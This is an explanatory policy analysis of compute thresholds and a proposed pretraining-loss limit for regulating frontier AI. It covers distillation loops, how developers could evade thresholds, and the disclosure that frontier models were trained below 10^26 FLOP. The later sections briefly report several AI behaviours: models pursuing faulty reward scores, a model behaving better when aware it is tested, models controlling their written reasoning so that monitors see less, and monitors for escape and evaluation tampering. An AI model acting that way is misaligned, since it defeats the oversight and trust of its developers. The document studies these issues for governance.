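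*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives a commercial reason to expect little deliberate avoidance. Extra inference makes every answer more expensive, so a company with many customers would undermine its own business. A model with 90 billion parameters, trained at Chinchilla's ratio, takes about 10^24 FLOP to train and 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to write each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP, or 1.8 × 10^18 with Ord's multiplier of 10,000. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP instead would use as much compute as about 550 million of these amplified answers. A popular chatbot would soon pass that number, and its owner would do better to train the bigger model.

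Someone with only a few questions, however, would need little extra compute. A thousand amplified answers would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of the compute used to train the small model. Extra inference at deployment is therefore a poor way for a large company to avoid the law, but it could be a good one for a small group with a narrow and harmful purpose, provided that the model can make use of the extra compute.

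The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability is also falling, by very roughly five to ten times a year according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 10,000-fold premium would disappear in four to six years. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to get 27 per cent right, and by December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Part of the fall in cost comes from better training of smaller models, which is a separate problem for the thresholds.

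### Training a model on its own best work

Ord's other concern is iterated distillation and amplification, a loop in which a developer trains each new model on answers the previous model reached through long reasoning. The reasoning amplifies the previous model, and the training distils the result into the new one.

The clearest demonstration is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program built at DeepMind and described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017). It uses a single neural network that takes a board position and outputs p, a probability for each possible move, and v, an estimate of who will win. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

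Before choosing a move, the program explores what might follow, using Monte Carlo tree search. In the first training run, it ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation followed promising or little-explored moves until it reached a new position, which the network evaluated. The search then produced a new set of probabilities, π, with the highest values for the moves explored most often. Moves chosen using π are usually much stronger than those chosen using p, the network's own probabilities, although the search relies on the same network.

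The program played against itself in this way and recorded each position, the search probabilities π and the eventual winner z. Training then adjusted the network's weights, θ, to reduce this quantity:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicted the winner correctly. The second falls as the move probabilities the network gives without search approach those that the search produced. The third penalizes very large weights, and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the network can produce without search some of what previously took 1,600 explorations to find. The next search starts from this improved network and finds even better moves. Ord calculates that a 40-day run, with 29 million games, went through this cycle about 1,160 times.

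Silver and colleagues rated the AlphaGo Zero program from the 40-day run on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. With search it reached 5,185. The network alone, playing whichever move it rated most probable, reached 3,055. Two earlier versions were rated with search: AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol, scored 3,739, and AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, scored 3,144. AlphaGo Zero's trained network without search therefore played almost as well as AlphaGo Fan did with it. Much of the strength that had required search at inference was now in the weights, though search still added more than 2,000 points.

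Go is unusually well suited to this loop because its rules determine the winner without error and with almost no compute, so z is always right. Similar checks exist for language models in mathematics and programming, but no rule determines whether an essay is insightful or a business plan is sound. Ord warned that the loop might also need larger models each time, or might work only in subjects where answers can be checked.

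It is hard to tell from outside whether companies now run a full loop. Ruiloba Portilla found the conditions for one in place but could not observe one in his data. By his median estimate, the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index falls 73-fold a year, which makes it much cheaper to produce long worked answers for training. That rate is very uncertain: weighting the same data another way gives 32,000-fold, and leaving out one group distorted by o1 gives 27-fold. Epoch AI's estimate is lower than all of these. Even at Epoch AI's rate, worked answers would become cheap enough to supply a loop within a few years, though this doesn't show that the loop would work.

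### How much of the loop a threshold counts

Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's computation went into playing games. In its first run, which lasted three days, it played 4.9 million games. If a game took about 200 moves, the searches evaluated roughly 1.6 × 10^12 positions. Training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or about 1.4 × 10^9 positions. Learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating one, so learning accounted for well under 1 per cent of the total.

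A law that counted only the computation used to adjust the weights would miss almost all of this. The European Union counts the computation used to generate synthetic data toward its systemic-risk threshold, so Ord expected a company running the loop to cross it. California's law does not mention synthetic data, so whether that computation counts is more open to dispute.

The European total also depends on how the company organises the loop. AlphaGo Zero kept training the same network, so its compute accumulated from round to round. A company could instead start each round with a fresh model and train it on the previous model's answers. This is distillation, and the Commission's guidelines don't count the compute used to train the parent model. If each round took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, six rounds would use 3 × 10^25, three times the threshold, but the last model's official total would still be 5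 × 10^24. However, the company would have to train each new model from scratch, and the Commission could still designate the model based on its capabilities.

Lawyers differ in how they describe the rule for distilled models. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that the original model's compute counts towards whether a smaller version qualifies as a general-purpose model. If the Commission applied the same approach to systemic risk, the company would gain nothing by starting afresh with a distilled model.

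### Models that never go on sale

Even a complete count achieves little if the duties begin only when a company releases the model. A company running the loop has good reason to keep its strongest model to itself, because it uses that model mainly to produce training material for the next one. Ord objects that the European threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the EU market. A company could go through many rounds without anyone outside knowing how capable its models had become, and regulators and the public would then face the result all at once.

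The text of the AI Act partly supports this reading. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Using an AI system inside the company can count as putting it into service. For general-purpose models, however, Article 2(1)(a) mentions only placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that using such a model internally triggers no obligations under the Act. Apollo Research treats the question as unsettled.

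The duty to notify the European Commission is a partial exception because it can arise long before release, so officials might know that a powerful model exists. But according to the Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Act applies to those who place a model on the European market. A company that never intended to sell that model there could dispute that it had to notify anyone.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer might exploit the gap. The developer trains a large "incognito" model above the threshold and never releases it, then distils it into a smaller model below the threshold and sells the smaller one. They estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to about ten. The plan's success would depend on how thoroughly regulators check compute reports and whether they ask about models that are not for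 sale.

A company could arrive at the same position without trying to avoid any law. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic made an ordinary commercial decision to hold back its large Opus model and use it to help train the mid-sized Sonnet. California's law covers such cases better than the European one because its reporting duties extend to internal use. However, the state sees only the company's own assessment, and only if the company has trained a model above the threshold.

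## Frontier models trained below the legal threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models take to train. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, and many took considerably less. The duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws begin at 10^26 FLOP.

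McCandlish attributed much of AI's recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. He expected AI to do more of the algorithm research, so capability might rise faster even if training runs stayed the same size. He wrote that a rule based only on a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss capable models, and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside regulation. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret from competitors. McCandlish accepted that publishing the figure would have some downside for Anthropic, but thought the issue mattered more.

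Kaplan (2026) disclosed the same figure that day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post mainly about pretraining loss. He also forecast that even a developer that put no limit on the speed of its own research might stay at the frontier without a training run above 10^26 FLOP, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

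### What the figure leaves open

McCandlish did not name the models, give a total for any of them or explain in the post how Anthropic counts. "Most" is imprecise because a year's releases include small models such as Haiku 5.5, so Anthropic could have trained the majority of its models below the threshold and its strongest ones above it.

In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public clues, said Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. He called the statement consistent with the Mythos and Fable models being above that level, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters (those used for any one token) and 120 training tokens per parameter. With C = 6 × N × D, where N is active parameters and D is training tokens, that comes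 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His new guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives about 7 × 10^25. The revision shows how far off a careful outsider can be when the company publishes nothing.

According to backslashN, McCandlish later confirmed that the compute figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get under the threshold by leaving those stages out. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

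An outside estimate by CSIS in May 2026 put three models above 10^26 FLOP, none of them a Claude model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI also used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although continuing the earlier trend would have required about 10^27 FLOP.

Better methods only partly explain why GPT-5 stayed below the threshold. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of that size would have occupied roughly half of them for three months. The company also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. That constraint eases as data centres grow, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Some frontier models may therefore have stayed below the threshold only because chips were scarce.

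### Duties on models and duties on developers

The legal effect of the disclosure depends on whether a duty applies to a particular model or to the company that trained it. Suppose a company with annual revenue above $500 million trains five models in a year, one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and four with 6 × 10^25 each. Under California's SB 53, the company must publish a transparency report when it releases the largest model, but not when it releases the other four. Training the largest model also makes the company subject to the Act's extra duties for large developers.

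If the company had never trained its largest model, it would have no duties under the Act, even if its other four models were as capable as they are now.

McCandlish's statement shows that a company can release models at or near the frontier without having to report on them to California. It doesn't show that Anthropic is exempt from the state's law, because a single model above 10^26 operations makes a developer subject to the law's duties, and "most" allows for several. Anthropic publishes system cards describing its models' tests and risks anyway, so the gap matters more with a company that does only what the law requires.

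If Kaplan's forecast is right, a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations. It would then also fall outside the duties on developers, however large its revenue.

The disclosure has much less effect in Europe, where the threshold for systemic risk is 10^25. McCandlish expects an American threshold at that level to cover more Claude models, which implies that some of them fall between the current American threshold and the European one. The European Act already covers those models.

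In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that laws should target large developers, as American financial and insurance regulation often does. They warned that criteria based on a model's characteristics, such as training compute, may quickly go out of date and be hard for a regulator to update. The state laws adopt only part of this idea, because they put some duties on developers but still use the compute of a developer's models to decide whether it has those duties. An outdated threshold therefore weakens the duties on developers as well as those tied to particular models.

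### How the compute for a given ability falls

Algorithmic progress is the explanation that McCandlish and Kaplan give. If better methods divide the compute needed for some ability by r each year, then an ability that takes C₀ today will take this much after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the yearly factor is r, a tenfold reduction takes log 10 / log r years, which is about 2.1 years when r is 3 and less than 7 months when r is 60.

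The top of the range can't have applied throughout the life of these laws. About 3.1 years passed between Biden's executive order and McCandlish's post. If the compute needed for a given ability fell 60-fold each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would have taken about 3 × 10^20 by the time of the post, roughly the training compute of a Chinchilla-style model with 1.6 billion parameters. It is very hard to believe anyone could train a model stronger than the original GPT-4 with so little compute. A 60-fold annual rate might still describe a short burst or particular abilities.

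The rate may be rising, however. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Thezvi also quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who considers gains in compute efficiency a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If algorithmic progress alone had doubled its pace from 3 times a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 9 (3 × 3) each year, and a tenfold reduction would take about a year.

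The trend towards small models trained on a lot of data has a less direct effect. The ratio of model size to compute-optimal size has been falling by about 42% a year. With the same compute, a model 0.58 times the size trains on about 1.7 times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter roughly triples each year. After two years, the model is about a third of the optimal size.

Training a smaller model on more data than is compute-optimal makes training less efficient. In the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with α and β both set to 0.3 (close to their fitted values), a model at a third of the optimal size needs about 40 per cent more training compute to reach the same loss. By itself, the trend towards smaller models therefore pushes them up towards a compute threshold. The trend would badly weaken a law based on the number of parameters, but not one based on training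 FLOP.

Small models also help developers stay under the threshold because they take less compute to run. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write an enormous number of attempts, and a model with half the parameters writes each token with about half the compute. The developer can therefore fit more reinforcement learning into the same total compute.

Distillation lowers a model's official compute total more directly, because SB 53's definition does not add the parent model's compute to that of the smaller model trained on its outputs. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 gained some of its ability from Mythos 5 this way.

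It matters which of these explanations is right for the Claude models. If a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is strong because of a parent model trained with more, the frontier still depends on at least one very large run, and that run brings the developer under the law. If the strength comes from better algorithms alone, no such run is necessary. Kaplan's forecast describes the second case, but McCandlish's figure is compatible with either.

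### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, and McCandlish says that it regarded 10^26 as a starting point. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold for a future American federal law. A developer would have to meet two conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

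The duties would also be heavier than California's. Developers would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator. The framework also sets out ways for a government agency to block dangerous models.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, objected to the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November, a few days before McCandlish's post. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about a hundred times below the 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He argued that the rules would therefore reach developers of less capable systems, and that large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones. He had been making similar arguments for over a year, and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using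 regulation to damage start-ups. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, answered that simple rules with thresholds protecting start-ups could benefit everyone, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports.

Sacks's objection holds for a threshold of 10^25 with no other condition. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run of that size cost about $7 million in 2024, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The objection is much weaker against Anthropic's proposal, which adds a revenue and spending condition. A company that spends $7 million on a training run but has little revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies covered as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. EconoTimes's account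 of Sacks's remarks does not mention the revenue and spending condition.

His figure of 10^27 also fits poorly with McCandlish's disclosure. If some models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations to train, they used less than ten times 10^25, and a threshold at 10^26 doesn't cover them. Other companies' leading models may well take more. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledges he can't see their data. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

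People disagree about which companies the rules should cover. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks rejected the idea of evaluators policing "competitors who aren't even at the frontier". On that view, a threshold should rise with the leading models. Anthropic bases its figure on its current understanding of the training needed for potentially dangerous models. A company a year behind today's leaders may have a model as strong as theirs were a year ago.

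Anthropic's proposal doesn't fully follow that reasoning either. Its revenue and spending condition protects start-ups by exempting them regardless of what their models can do. A small company that trained efficiently, or built on someone else's open-weight model, could produce a dangerous model and have no duties under the proposal.

### Whether a lower number would last

If a rule is meant to catch models with a particular dangerous ability, lowering its threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP extends the time it works by at most as long as algorithms take to become ten times more efficient. Some of that time has already passed, because many models are trained with well under 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP today. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, developers could reach that ability with 10^25 FLOP in about 20 months. If it improves 60-fold a year,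 they could do so in a little over 5 months.

Legislation is slow by comparison. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act six months after the legislature passed it. Illinois's audits begin 18 months after its governor signed the law. At the slow rate of progress, a new threshold would be useful for a while before it needed changing, but at the fast rate it could be out of date before it took effect.

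Anthropic anticipates part of this problem. Its framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and it suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense because the FLOP needed for dangerous models may fall. To keep pace with falling compute needs, each yearly review would have to lower the compute threshold by a factor of 3 to 60. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since moved further from compute thresholds. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability limits to compute caps for controlling the pace of development, though he proposed no specific values.

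Repeatedly lowering a compute threshold eventually defeats its purpose as a filter. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the chips for a training run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $700,000, and for 10^23 about $70,000. A threshold that started at 10^25 and fell threefold a year would reach 10^23 in a little over four years, when it would cover many university laboratories and small companies. A revenue condition could still exempt them, but coverage would then depend almost entirely on revenue.

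The problem is more serious for proposals that would prohibit training above a threshold. Barnett considers an international agreement of this kind, under which governments would monitor large groups of chips. Exempting small developers would defeat the agreement, because any of them might train a prohibited model. Each improvement in algorithms would force governments to lower the threshold and monitor smaller groups of chips, and the approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train such a model. Barnett therefore wants the agreement to restrict research on more efficient training as well. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

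A lower threshold works better for identifying the leading developers. When algorithms improve, companies usually train a stronger model instead of using less compute, so their largest runs need not shrink. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Kaplan's forecast concerns staying under 10^26, so even if it is right, frontier runs could be well above 10^25. A threshold of 10^25 could therefore identify the leading companies for years after it stopped covering every model with a given dangerous ability.

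The rules that apply once a company crosses the threshold then matter more than the exact number. Under Anthropic's framework, a covered developer's risk report would include every model it offers to outside users and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would appear in the report if its developer had also trained one above the threshold and met the financial condition. California could adopt this reporting rule while keeping its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The reports would then include many of the models McCandlish described, as long as Anthropic still trained at least one model above the threshold.

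## A proposed limit on pretraining loss

Compute thresholds lose force when developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, proposed limiting pretraining loss, which is a closer measure of a model's ability. AI developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the current practice of checking the reasoning that a model writes out for signs of misconduct.

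Pachocki is particularly worried about AI doing research on pretraining. OpenAI's models had recently begun solving open problems in mathematics one after another, and he thinks a similar run of discoveries about pretraining could come as soon as 2027. He expects AI to speed up safety research too, but probably not by enough. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

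### Loss and perplexity

For a text of n tokens, where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came i-th, the pretraining loss L (also called cross-entropy loss) and the perplexity are:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i

perplexity = e^L

OpenAI publishes L and calls it log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, the unit is the nat, as ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity* explains. Assuming OpenAI follows that convention, a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of e^0.76, or about 2.14. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.14 equally likely tokens. (If OpenAI used base-2 logarithms, the perplexity would be 1.69, but the ranking of models would be the same.)

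The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company keeps out of training, according to the Hindustan Times. The last column below shows the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the correct tokens, which equals 1 divided by the perplexity.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
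| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| OpenAI's unreleased model of November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

Microsoft's figure comes from its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, whom thezvi quotes. OpenAI let Microsoft use its test set, and the two companies split text into tokens the same way, so the numbers are directly comparable. Suleyman puts MAI-2 Base roughly level with the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

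OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Thezvi objects that the breakthrough in mathematics may not have come from the lower loss, because nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Either way, developers would have to choose a limit without knowing which abilities models would gain below it.

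### Why loss registers better algorithms

Loss is a result of training, so it falls when a developer cleans its data or improves its model's design, even if the compute stays the same. A loss limit could therefore apply to the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Regulators would also have less need to decide whether the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a parent model counts towards a model's total.

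OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much improvement a compute count can miss. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes GPT-4.5 as about a tenfold increase in pretraining scale over GPT-4. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, about 0.034 lower than GPT-4's. If every tenfold increase lowered loss by the same amount, getting from 0.876 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take 3.4 such increases, or about 2,400 times more compute. No company expanded its training runs nearly that much between February 2025 and November 2026. Two models are too few to establish a reliable rate, but most of the drop in loss probably came from better methods and data.

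Loss also has advantages over capability tests. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't hit a maximum score the way a test does. Pachocki points out that GPT-4 had nearly exhausted the benchmarks people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the problem persists and that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

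### Reinforcement learning leaves the loss unchanged

Kaplan replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own pretraining losses. He agrees that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool. But pretraining loss describes the model at the end of pretraining, so it doesn't reflect anything the model later learns from reinforcement learning.

To show how much this matters, he compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method that puts the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models on the same scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. 机器之心 gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

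| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose developers had agreed not to let pretraining loss go below 0.89. The agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. A stricter limit of 0.903 would have stopped both and still allowed GPT-4o, but only by relying on a difference of 0.002. It would also have allowed o1, which had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o.

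Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

These differences are large: the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is wider than the 16.4-point gap between Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, and the strongest model Anthropic was using internally that November. The index may somewhat overstate the abilities of reasoning models, because benchmarks lean heavily towards mathematics and programming. But this does little to help the case for a loss limit, since Pachocki's main worry is AI that does AI research, which depends heavily on both skills.

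*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A lower bound is enough for a warning, because a very low loss means the model is probably at least as capable as earlier ones. But a limit needs an upper bound, because it is meant to keep developers who respect it from building anything too capable to monitor.

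Pachocki had already listed this weakness. He wrote that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity, and he proposed basing limits on perplexity "and other measurements". If he is right that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities already present from pretraining, then a model's pretraining loss does limit how capable it can become. The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues partly support him. But when OpenAI released GPT-4o, nobody could have predicted from its loss how much reinforcement learning would improve a model like it.

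### Different tokenizers and test texts

A limit shared by several companies would require comparable measurements of loss. OpenAI and Microsoft have them because they use the same test text and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), but most developers use their own.

Suppose one tokenizer divides a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and another divides it into 1,200. Two models, one using each tokenizer, predict the code equally well, with a total loss of 760 nats each. The first model's loss per token is 0.76 and the second's is 0.63, so the second appears to have passed Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 even though it is no better at predicting the code.

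This problem has a fairly simple solution. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* multiplies the loss per token by the number of tokens to recover the total, then adjusts to a common token count. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Finding a common test text is harder. Smith, Richardson and Dodge (2023) built a benchmark, Paloma, that measures fit to 546 kinds of English text and code, so that researchers need not assume a result on one kind holds for the others. OpenAI's numbers come from code alone, which Pachocki warns is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. Anthropic measured its losses, from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its November model, on its own data and in its own units, so they cannot be compared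 with OpenAI's 0.732. A common text would also have to stay secret, because a developer could lower its model's loss by training on it. Each company would therefore need a way to test its models on text it could not see.

Comparability matters less for some purposes. Thezvi argues that the trend within each company's own models matters most at first, and each company can publish that now.

Even on the same text with the same tokenizer, a lower loss does not guarantee more correct predictions. For example, in a text of ten tokens with two possible choices for each, a model that gives its first choice a probability of 0.7 every time and is right seven times has a loss of 0.61. A model that gives its first choice 0.99 every time and is right eight times has a higher loss, 0.93, because it gave the correct token a probability of only 0.01 in the two cases it got wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always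 Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, and that a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if its accuracy rises to match. This problem is a lesser concern than reinforcement learning when loss is measured over millions of tokens and the differences are large.

### Raising the loss on purpose

Under a limit, developers would benefit from making a model's pretraining loss look worse than necessary. According to 机器之心, Kaplan describes several ways to do this without weakening the finished model.

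A company could get around the limit by changing how pretraining ends. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to the weights gradually towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could alter that schedule, measure the loss, and make up the difference later. It could also add other training objectives alongside next-token prediction, or use text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once and next-token loss is no longer the natural measure. Or it could move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement. Pachocki acknowledges that the boundary between training stages can blur.

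None of this would cost much, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. A compute threshold is harder to manipulate, because cutting compute weakens the model. Kaplan thinks a capability index is too, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. He may be too confident, given Heim and Koessler's warning about deliberately poor test results.

These are possible workarounds, and nobody has had a reason to use them yet. Inspectors with access to the training code could catch some of them, but would have more trouble with a change that a company could defend as good engineering.

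### Whether the limit would make models safer

Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, and that these models would be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring is faulty, a model can learn to pursue the score instead of doing the task properly. Kaplan links some recent misbehaviour to faulty environments.

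As evidence that stronger pretraining helps, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the same post-training. An automated audit scored each model for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better partly for that reason. The comparison varies the strength of pretraining, while his prediction is about what happens when companies increase reinforcement learning on a fixed base.

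OpenAI has evidence that as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when told to. But he says developers can also make the monitoring models stronger. According to IT之家, he means monitors that look for specific misconduct, such as escaping from a restricted environment or tampering with an evaluation.

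Neither company has shown which danger is greater. Pachocki's limit would slow the decline in readable reasoning but might increase score-seeking. Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and combine it with a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the results, including those for unreleased models.

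### Faster pretraining gains in 2026

Kaplan's clearest examples date from 2024 and early 2025, before pretraining gains picked up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

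Anthropic's figures for 2026 suggest that loss now ranks models better than it did. 机器之心 gives both numbers for seven recent models, listed here from highest loss to lowest:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
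| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Loss and the index rank the models in the same order, except for Opus 5.5 and the August internal model, which are out of order by 1.6 points. A loss limit applied to these models would have stopped roughly the ones it was meant to stop. This match overstates the support for a limit, because both measures improve over time and would agree to some extent even if they were barely related. Reinforcement learning also still matters. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the index rose 4.7 points while the loss hardly changed.

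OpenAI's numbers are also puzzling because the capability indices show no acceleration comparable to the sevenfold acceleration in loss reduction. If lower loss drives capability, capability gains should have sped up markedly too. This is stranger still if, as Pachocki expects, each small reduction in loss matters more as the loss approaches that of a perfect predictor.

Measurement may be part of the explanation. Thezvi doubts Ord's suggestion of an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. This change could have hidden some early progress if OpenAI did not correct for it, but it came too early to explain a break in 2026. METR suggested another explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). It suggested that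 models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which affects their scores on capability tests but not their loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

If pretraining remains a major source of gains, a loss limit would constrain developers far more than it would have in 2024. It would also give them a reason to rely on reinforcement learning again, so adopting the limit could cause it to lose force again. Pachocki's "other measurements" would therefore have to include, from the start, some test of the finished model.

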